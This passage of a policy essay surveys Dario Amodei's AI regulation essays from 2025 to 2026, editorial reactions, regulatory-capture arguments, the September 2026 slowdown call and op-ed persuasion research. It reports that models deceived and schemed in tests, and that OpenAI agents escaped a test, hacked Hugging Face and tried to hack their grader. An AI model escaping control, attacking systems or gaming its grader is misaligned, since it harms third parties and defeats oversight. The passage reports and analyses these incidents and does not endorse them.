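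Reason's headline is hard to reconcile with what Amodei asked for. A disclosure rule does not keep competitors off the market, because a company that publishes its safety policies can keep selling its product. Mittelsteadt himself called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go". The article's better criticism comes from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that many state proposals went beyond transparency to audits, liability and even criminal penalties. By opposing the moratorium, Amodei was also protecting those proposals, whether or not he supported them.

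The Senate deleted the moratorium less than four weeks later. On 7 July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave the details of Amodei's standard, which would have applied only to the largest developers and systems. Axios (2025) described transparency as "a light-touch way to approach policy" and quoted Anthropic's warning that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because AI testing methods become outdated within months. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which would bind the company itself, and Amodei says it also supported the New York and Illinois laws.

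### Twenty thousand words on a personal website

In 2026 Amodei published his main arguments on his own site, where he had posted an optimistic essay in 2024, but now he was using the site to campaign for laws. "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January, is about 20,000 words long, roughly twenty times the length of an ordinary guest essay in the Times.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. Each is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinks ten times as fast as other people. The adviser should ask whether the country is hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator or company controls it, whether it will put everyone else out of work, and what upheavals its inventions will cause. Amodei thinks AI this powerful could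 be one or two years away.

He argues that companies can't assume AI models will do what their makers want, because models have already deceived, schemed and cheated in tests. But he also rejects the argument that training on many kinds of task will inevitably teach a model to seek power because power helps with all of them. He says this assumes a model with one narrow goal, when real models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He worries instead that a model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players.

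Amodei's argument is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's 2023 argument because Amodei assumes only some harmful behavior in a capable system and doesn't claim that disaster is certain. But his reason for doubting the pessimists also applies to his own optimism. If nobody can predict a model's behavior from first principles, his belief that "our odds are good" is also a guess. He calls misalignment a risk with "a measurable probability" but doesn't give a measurement there.

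Amodei wanted governments to start with disclosure, impose as little as possible, and keep stronger measures for when there is better evidence of concrete danger. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim thought this sequence too slow for Amodei's own forecast. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California didn't enact a disclosure law until September 2025. At that pace, Congress is unlikely to agree on a stricter law in the year or two that Amodei expects to have left.

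### From disclosure to blocking a release

By June, Amodei had moved much closer to his critics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that transparency was the right approach while the dangers were vague, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Mythos, which showed in April that a model could threaten banks and infrastructure. He wants frontier models to be treated like aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines may fly them.

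Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, with protections against political favoritism. Companies would also have to secure their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic also proposed economic measures, such as wage insurance and a larger social safety net.

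This plan would go further than SB 1047, about which Amodei says he had "mixed feelings", because outside testers and the government would make the first judgment about danger instead of the developer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published with the essay, also opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong. Anthropic had changed its mind about mandatory standards within a year. The Decoder reports Amodei's explanation that the risks hadn't been clear enough for precise rules, which is plausible, since The Economist's editors also changed their position after Mythos.

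But the plan's power over releases would do little about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, where AI would do most of its research on building better AI. A model could also escape its developers before anyone applied to release it. Amodei accepts that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than airplanes and need stricter rules, but he doesn't want to "get ahead of ourselves". He also writes that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology, so waiting again could repeat the delay.

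Axios reported on the essay on 10 June, and within days the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. He had asked for the government to have a similar power to block models, but with independent tests and protections against arbitrary decisions, which were absent here.

### What an editor adds

On his own site, Amodei could define his terms at length, add footnotes, choose the headline and publish on the day Anthropic released its proposals. He also did not have to cut his discussion of five kinds of danger to a thousand words, which usually means keeping only the most alarming one. Anyone can read the essays without a subscription.

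Amodei's January essay might have benefited from an editor. Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, called it "rambling and in desperate need of a decent edit", and one of his readers reported giving up on it. The law lecturer Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, mostly liked the essay but thought 38 pages was too long for general readers. He also noticed that Amodei begins by separating "powerful AI" from ordinary AI but later loses the distinction, so someone who sees only an excerpt may think that a routine chatbot needs the same rules as powerful AI.

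Editors check facts and print replies, as The Economist did for Taylor and Summers. They can also disclose a writer's connections, as Fortune did in its note about Wiener's office. Amodei was fairly open without an editor. He wrote that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its June proposals, and he thanked nine people by name for comments on his draft, including the columnist Matt Yglesias and Brad Carson, who helps run the political group Public First Action. But he chose those readers himself and could ignore their advice. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million in February, which the essay doesn't mention. A newspaper might have asked him to disclose it.

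Journalists did some of this checking after the January essay appeared. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalled that Amodei had predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI wrote 20 to 40 percent of the code. Kahn's readers could use that record to judge the new forecasts, but people who read only the essay would not have seen it.

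Self-publishing works for Amodei because reporters cover whatever he writes. The Spectator's editors based a leading article on his January essay, which no newspaper had commissioned. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay was aimed at people who knew the basics and would listen "given the source". Researchers who are less famous or have no company behind them have more to gain from publishing in a newspaper or magazine. Bengio and Hinton both wrote for TIME in December 2025, and Geoffrey Irving published his call for a pause there in 2026.

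### Marketing, capture and the reply

One accusation of self-interest made against the essays is that they are advertising. Kahn called the January essay partly "a novella-length marketing message", though he didn't think Amodei was insincere. Much of Anthropic's safety work makes its models more reliable and easier to control, which businesses want. The essay also repeatedly mentions the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's model Claude, which distinguishes Claude from rival products.

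Reason made the other accusation, regulatory capture. The usual reply is that Amodei asks for rules that would bind Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the June framework would require every frontier developer to test its models, publish summaries, accept independent evaluation and issue regular risk reports. Anthropic would be one of the first companies covered. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exempt most small companies, although Frazier says start-ups dispute that this protects them.

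The reply is incomplete because a company can benefit from a rule that it supports and must follow. Suppose a testing law costs every large developer $100 million a year, and Anthropic already spends $80 million on such tests. The law would cost Anthropic another $20 million, but a careless rival the full $100 million. Anthropic would gain an advantage without excluding any start-ups. But any effective safety law has this result, since its purpose is to make careless companies do what careful ones already do, so the advantage is very little evidence of why Anthropic wants the law.

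The reply also doesn't cover everything Amodei recommends. In June he also called for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and deny them to their adversaries. This would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors much more than it would hurt Anthropic. He has a serious argument for it, that a country three years behind in AI might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Marines. But he can't defend it by pointing to his own sacrifice, and Altman couldn't either when he asked for data centers.

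Warnings that critics call advertising can also hurt a company, because frightening the public can bring in regulators and turn voters against data centers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that public worry about AI is justified and isn't a "PR problem" for the industry to fix with better marketing. This is an unusual position for a chief executive, but it could still appeal to customers who want a supplier that takes danger seriously.

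### What would tell the motives apart

What companies publish can be compared with what they ask for in private. Letters to legislators and proposed amendments are better evidence for this than American lobbying reports, because companies must disclose how much they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take.

In an unpublished 2022 paper, OpenAI told European officials that its general-purpose models shouldn't automatically count as high-risk under the EU's draft AI Act. The paper became public in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate to consider licences. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying it preferred federal rules. A company can honestly favor one kind of rule over another, but OpenAI was more enthusiastic about regulation in general than about either of these laws. Lessig (2024) made a similar charge against powerful technology interests in *Big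 Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, though he wasn't neutral, having signed the letter supporting the bill.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is more consistent. It asked for a weaker bill in one public letter and, after amendments, judged in another that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Transformer accuses Anthropic of watering down bills, but in this case the company asked for the same light rules it defended in public. Amodei says he wants light rules because rigid requirements can become useless very quickly. If Anthropic fixes a list of safety measures in advance, he says, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance work. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have said the same, so the letters aren't enough to establish his motive.

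Choices that put business at risk reveal more about motives. Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on military use of its model, which is hard to explain as regulatory capture. But Transformer points out that Amodei warns about undemocratic countries with large data centers while letting such countries invest in his company. His stated fears don't easily explain that decision.

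Some people who own no shares in AI companies make similar arguments. Bengio had no AI company to protect when he supported SB 1047, and Toner and McCauley wanted governments to restrain a company that they had failed to control. They could all be wrong, and each had a reputation at stake. But an interest in selling Claude doesn't explain why they wanted regulation, so their agreement is better evidence for it than any chief executive's sincerity.

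The next Congress may show more clearly whether Anthropic meant what it published. If Congress offers to override state laws in return for weak federal duties, a company seeking only its own advantage would accept, because the deal would save it money. Accepting would require Anthropic to abandon the condition it set in June. If Anthropic meant what it published, it would lobby against the deal and keep asking for a government power to block Anthropic's models.

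## The September 2026 call for a slowdown

In June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model, but he didn't ask anyone to build models more slowly. In September he did, and the heads of three rival developers agreed with him the same day. The demands of this kind that opinion writers had judged before came mostly from theorists, senators and campaigners. Because this one came from the companies that would have to slow down, much of the argument was about their motives.

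### From the employees' petition to Trump's rejection

Employees of the leading AI companies acted before their bosses did. In July more than 1,200 of them backed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international means of slowing development. That summer a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

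On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson wrote in *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (The Vindicator, 2026) that the post drew 165 million views and that within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a Cabinet-level agency to police AI.

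Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on his website four days later, on Saturday 12 September. It was 3,800 words long, according to a New York Times news report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). By that night, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the developer xAI, had all publicly agreed. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters.

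These people seldom agree. Musk calls Altman "Scam Altman", and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought Altman was selling AI too fast, as Ough noted on the British opinion site UnHerd (*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the call for a slowdown as a rare moment of agreement but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One of them was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had argued against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. The following Tuesday he and Amodei spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). Nvidia sells the chips that the companies race to buy, so Huang's interest in speed was as obvious as anyone's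 interest in a slowdown.

President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that the United States led China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported that he also called the insiders' warnings a "HOAX", and noted that his family business has invested heavily in the AI sector.

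### Amodei's argument

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He wrote that this process, if unrestrained, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He said the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. He thought that a more capable swarm with equally bad goals could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents, so he told every company to act as if the attack had been its own.

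The damage an AI system can do depends on how capable it is and how far its goals differ from what its makers intended. Capability was rising quickly, while alignment research still needed people to run experiments and understand them. A slower rise in capability would give alignment research time to catch up, and Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense. The question then, he wrote, was "what would you do with the extra time?" The 2023 models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he argued, researchers can see in detail what can go wrong.

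That is a fair point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also asked for regulators, auditors and a way of tracking computing power. Governments could have built those without a dangerous model to study. In September 2026 Amodei had to propose several of them from scratch, when he estimated that a catastrophic swarm might be six months away.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
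2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would raise legal problems, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anybody can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to impose it on other companies. Altman accepted the same arrangement for OpenAI within a day, according to The Vindicator.

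Having evaluators work inside the companies doesn't slow anyone down. Only the agreements with other companies and countries would do that, and neither existed. Amodei's outline also doesn't specify a pace. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast" and that pacing wouldn't mean halting training. In September, then, the companies had promised to let evaluators observe them but hadn't promised to slow down by any particular amount. To that extent, Parmy Olson was right to complain that the auditors only postponed the problem.

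Amodei cites banking as a precedent for the evaluators, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But those supervisors work for the government and have legal powers over the bank, whereas METR would be there at Anthropic's invitation. An invited expert can still do valuable work by investigating and publishing what it finds, but it can't order the company to stop.

### The editorials

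On 17 September, The Irish Times (2026) published the most favorable known editorial, headlined "time for a pause". Its summary line called for international agreement on regulation because "the industry cannot set its own rules". The editors therefore wanted more than Amodei, who had ruled out a halt and given the industry a large part in setting the pace. Bloomberg and The Economist had both rejected a pause in 2023, and no known British editorial from that year had asked for one.

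The paper had been moving this way for some time. After the 2023 summit it called international cooperation vital. In April 2026, after fear of Anthropic's Mythos model led the US treasury secretary to summon Wall Street's leaders, The Irish Times (2026) called self-regulation "a dangerous myth" and compared AI with an unregulated financial sector. Irish readers had reason to take the comparison seriously, because their country's lightly supervised banks collapsed in 2008 and taxpayers bailed them out. On 14 October, as Dublin hosted an international AI summit, The Irish Times (2026) described the questions AI raises as "real, serious and potentially existential". Several big American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so local business would have preferred less critical editorials.

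*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, ridiculed the call for a slowdown. In the full headline, the editors told Amodei to "Shut Up And Dribble", an insult that a Fox News host had aimed at the basketball player LeBron James in 2018 for talking about politics. They called Amodei "the most annoying CEO in the country" and agreed with David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks had told the companies that if they were so worried, they should stop without asking for permission, a cartel or a regulator. He wrote that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers already avoid unpredictable models.

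The editorial makes two inconsistent arguments. Near the beginning, the editors agree that a worried company should "stop the coding", but in the last line they want technology leaders to "shut up and code". Telling Anthropic to stop would be bad advice if China would win whenever American companies slow down, and if Anthropic can safely stop alone, a slowdown would help China less than the editors suggest. The advice to stop seems intended to call Amodei's bluff rather than to propose a policy. In November, Geoffrey Irving made a serious proposal for a single laboratory to pause.

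The editors also borrowed a comparison from John Podhoretz, the editor of Commentary magazine. In October 1945 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands and wanted international control of atomic energy. Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist", but he still pursued the policy. In November 1945 he joined Britain and Canada in proposing a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in 1946 his government offered to hand the technology to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The refusal is a good reason to doubt that a rival will agree, but this history doesn't support the editors' view that only a fool would ask.

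The Vindicator, a newspaper in Youngstown, Ohio, published a column by Erickson that its website files under "Editorials". The Alpena News, a Michigan paper, carried the same column under a different headline, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The column is therefore one syndicated writer's opinion and doesn't show what either paper's editors think.

Editorials in China and the United Arab Emirates took different positions. China's state-backed Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In the UAE, whose government has invested heavily in AI, The National's *It's time to end the hyperbole about AI* (2026) asked people to "regulate risks and ensure humans remain in charge". It appeared six days after Amodei's essay, but an Arab media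 summit in Dubai was discussing AI that week, so it may not have been a reply to him. The Charleston City Paper's editorial of the same month called on Congress to regulate AI but did not address a slowdown.

No position on the call is known from the editorial boards of The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal, The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg, The Guardian or The Times, but some of their columnists responded. John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in a column reprinted by The Straits Times, wanted stronger safeguards because he feared a public backlash. In The Washington Post, Megan McArdle saw reasons to doubt the companies' worst fears but warned against making AI safety a "political team sport", since both sides would lose if the fears came true. The Week quoted her beside Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic, who likened AI to an alien invasion and complained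 that humanity had met it with the usual partisan gridlock. The summary of *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), an article in The Irish Times' business section, concedes that slowing innovation will be practically and politically hard but calls it "the right decision".

### Would China gain?

Trump and the Free Beacon's editors thought a slowdown would help China. So did Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, for UnHerd. Leavy conceded that Trump is not a technologist, but thought his instincts were often correct and that he was right about the race with China.

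Suppose, for example, that American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and then work at half speed for two years. If the Chinese companies continue at full speed, they gain a year and finish six months ahead. Something would have to slow the Chinese companies by a quarter for the two sides to finish level, and by half for the American companies to keep their six-month lead.

Amodei had an answer to this, which the Free Beacon's editors left out. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Because those companies rely on distillation, they would have less to copy if the leading companies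 slowed down, which somewhat supports his case even without new rules.

Whether this would be enough depends on how long the slowdown lasts. In July The Economist thought that staggered releases and China's shortage of chips could gain America months, or a year at most. If that is right, American companies could probably slow down for a few months without falling behind China, but they would fall behind over the year or two that Amodei would like unless China slowed down too. The agreement with China therefore matters more to his plan than its place at the end of the list suggests. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused.

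Amodei's request to keep chips from China makes that refusal more likely. He wanted Beijing to accept limits on AI while Washington cut off China's supply of chips, and the Global Times's editors concluded that his real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". Some American critics thought so too. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, published in the newsletter Hard Reset, Shultz (2026) accused him of stirring up an AI Cold War while denying it.

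The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the 1970s, even as the two superpowers signed treaties limiting nuclear missiles. But those treaties helped both sides and left neither permanently behind. It would be harder to persuade China to accept a deal that kept it in second place.

The Global Times objected to Amodei's terms but warned in its editorial that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". It is encouraging that the paper took the danger seriously enough to use it as an argument, which Trump did not do that day.

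Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping on a state visit later that month. The White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) applauded it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's research. But the Free Beacon's editors had written that cooperation with China would mean giving up the American lead, and Trump had set up the hotline without giving up any of it.

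### Would the leading company gain?

Erickson's column gives the fullest version of the regulatory capture argument. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for forty years without approving a new major carrier. He thinks AI companies want the same protection from new competitors.

Erickson found his best evidence in Amodei's own essay. Amodei wrote that, because of antitrust law, it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least allowed them. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a promise to improve their products more slowly could easily break it. Erickson also noticed that Amodei asked for audits, which a large company can easily afford, but didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does.

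The suspicion also appeared in a liberal magazine, the Washington Monthly, where Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they also proposed a way to organize safety talks among the companies in the meantime. Their position is more useful than Erickson's for anyone who thinks the danger might be real, because the companies could discuss how to contain their agents, with officials in the room, without also settling how quickly each of them will release a product.

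The Washington Examiner's business columnist took a harsher view of Anthropic's finances. According to the summary of *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), the company can't afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Altman, Musk and Hassabis were all trying to overtake Anthropic, so they would have been foolish to endorse a slowdown that helped only the leader. Their support makes much more sense if a slowdown would protect the whole leading group from other competitors.

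Erickson names Meta, whose open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, as the outsider with the most to lose. He expects that gap to close by itself unless Washington keeps it open. Whether a slowdown would keep it open depends on what is limited. If every company may improve only half as fast, a rival four months behind will need eight months to reach the leader's current level. A ceiling on capabilities would close the gap, because the rival could keep improving until it caught up with the leader at the ceiling. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, which favor whichever company is ahead.

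That doesn't prove he chose it for that reason. He worried that capability was rising too quickly for safety research to keep up, and limiting the rate is the natural remedy. But it does give legislators reason to ask for a version of the rule that lets a company's competitors catch up. If the company's leaders say that safety is their only motive, they should be willing to accept it.

Some of Erickson's other points are weaker. He fears that start-ups would fail an approval process tied to model size, though a size threshold would spare most of them. He reports that 76 percent of sampled accounts that shared Coxon's post were foreign, which isn't surprising, because most users of the big social networks live outside the United States. He also writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large round of investment. Moskovitz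 took part in that round, but Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it.

The connections do deserve attention, since both men invested in Anthropic and also fund much of the movement for AI regulation. Erickson uses this to cast doubt on Coxon, who had spent no more than four months at the company and had once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. But who paid for Coxon's studies has no bearing on whether his warning is true. The connections matter more for the evaluators. Sacks accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and an inspector should have no ties to the company it inspects. If a public body chose and paid the inspectors, as in banking, nobody would have to rely on Anthropic's choice.

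Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Investors usually pay for growth, so a chief executive who only wanted a high share price would be unlikely to announce that his company should improve its products more slowly. But Erickson pointed to a CNBC report that the company would list a public backlash against AI among the risks to its business, and a reputation for restraint might reduce that risk. The timing therefore does not show whether the call was meant to help the share sale.

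### Should companies set their own pace?

Some critics wanted AI to slow down but didn't want Amodei in charge of the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He called the current fight among a few unrestrained companies for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Anthropic was winning that competition. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thought people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power."

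In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wrote in the left-leaning New Republic that Trump was "a fool" to say AI needed no regulation, but that readers shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Irish Times's editors took the same view. This objection differs from those about China and profits because it gives people a reason to want binding rules sooner and no reason to want faster AI development.

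Amodei largely agrees in principle. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In November he proposed a law, and the remaining dispute is over who writes it.

In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously and admires some of what Anthropic does, examined it at length in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He described it as a variation on an existing proposal called the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He thought it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. In June Anthropic had opposed federal preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as what it replaced. If Mowshowitz is right, the draft broke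 that condition or came close to doing so. This is only one reader's view of a draft, but it supports Noah's warning about letting companies write the rules.

The problem for these critics in September was that nobody else was willing to do it. Trump had refused, and Congress had passed nothing. Hanley and Rao acknowledged this by describing their scheme as one to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Politico's Liam Dillon, quoted in The Week, wrote that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah, Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, were going ahead with regulation against Trump's wishes. Until a government acts, the practical choice is between a pace companies set for themselves and no limit at all. A voluntary slowdown is better than nothing, provided it doesn't become an excuse for not passing a law.

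### From the White House accord to early December

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps for the whole industry similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed, and that Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

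That list includes Nvidia, whose head had told everyone to run, and Meta, the company Erickson expected a slowdown to hurt. Trump and the companies could agree on inspection because it doesn't limit how fast the companies go. Inspection makes a later limit more practical, since officials can't enforce one without knowing how fast each company is going. But the accord didn't settle the question Amodei had raised in September.

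In his second essay, in November, Amodei addressed that question more directly. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully the builders train a model, test it and hold it back, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He hopes that one careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

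This probably works for practices that attract staff or customers, such as publishing a risk report. It is much less likely to work for a slowdown, which gives customers a weaker product than they could have had. Amodei himself describes the main difficulty, which is that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but by leading it also speeds up everyone else. And if the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, then a great deal depends on the least careful of them, whom no amount of good example may reach. That is a strong argument for a law, and he now made it. He wanted any AI safety law to include at least five things:

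- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

The speed limits fill the largest gap in the September plan, because they would restrict the process that Amodei thought was making AI advance so fast. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but did not say there what would change its mind. The Irish Times had asked for a pause two months earlier, so it and Amodei still disagreed strongly on this point.

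OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Unlike the speed limits in Amodei's essay, these limits would hold AI at a given level of ability until a company qualified to go further, which would give slower developers a chance to catch up.

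OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the ceiling on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower number means a better model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that the measure would work. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because that can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity.

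His criticism is serious, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers must be good at planning and hacking as well as predicting text. The Economist reported in 2023 that testing models for danger was "more art than science", and three years later the two leading companies still disagreed about what to measure. It is not known how editorial boards judged the accord, Amodei's second essay or OpenAI's limits.

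## Whether editorials and guest essays change minds or laws

A single opinion article can change readers' minds, and some of the change lasts for weeks. Showing that such articles change laws is much harder, partly because opinion writers, lawmakers and voters all react to the same events.

### Randomized tests of op-eds

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two experiments with real newspaper op-eds, none about AI. The first had 3,571 participants from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five libertarian op-eds or nothing to read, then asked everyone the same policy questions. One op-ed argued for a flat income tax, and another said that politicians were bullying scientists who doubted alarming claims about the climate.

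On the main question for each topic, readers ended up between 0.43 and 0.92 points closer to the writer's position on a seven-point scale. A later correction, *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, puts the average effect at 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 70th. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and little more had faded after thirty. The researchers tentatively suggest that an op-ed brings an argument to mind, an effect that soon fades, but also gives people information, which they keep.

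The second experiment tested four of the op-eds on 2,181 professionals, including journalists, think-tank scholars, and congressional and state legislative staff. The professionals' views moved about half as far as the public's, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. An op-ed criticizing the Department of Veterans Affairs lowered the public's confidence in the department by 0.77 points but the professionals' by only 0.05, perhaps because the professionals already knew the criticisms. About 7 percent of the people invited took part, so the participants may not be typical. The researchers surveyed them again after ten days but not after a month.

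The libertarian Cato Institute paid the participants in the first experiment and employed two of the three researchers. Its scholars also wrote most of the op-eds, so it had an interest in finding that op-eds work. But the data are public, and the correction, which recalculates figures from them, leaves the conclusions unchanged. Democrats also moved toward the libertarian positions, though less than Republicans did.

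The bigger problem is that the participants read the articles because a researcher asked them to, whereas newspaper readers skip most of what they see. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even the most successful op-ed reaches about 0.2 percent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. Coppock and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers sent randomly chosen Virginians either The Washington Post or the conservative Washington Times. Neither paper changed recipients' opinions about political events much, although both increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor.

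### Predictable and surprising editorials

Research on election endorsements is more relevant to editorials, because an endorsement gives the newspaper's own view. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns that asked people which newspaper they read and how they planned to vote. They found that endorsements win votes, especially among moderates, but that predictable endorsements win fewer. The New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 persuaded less than 1 percent of its readers to switch, according to Brown University (2011), where Knight worked. The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) reported that surprising endorsements moved up to 3 percent of readers in an earlier version of the study.

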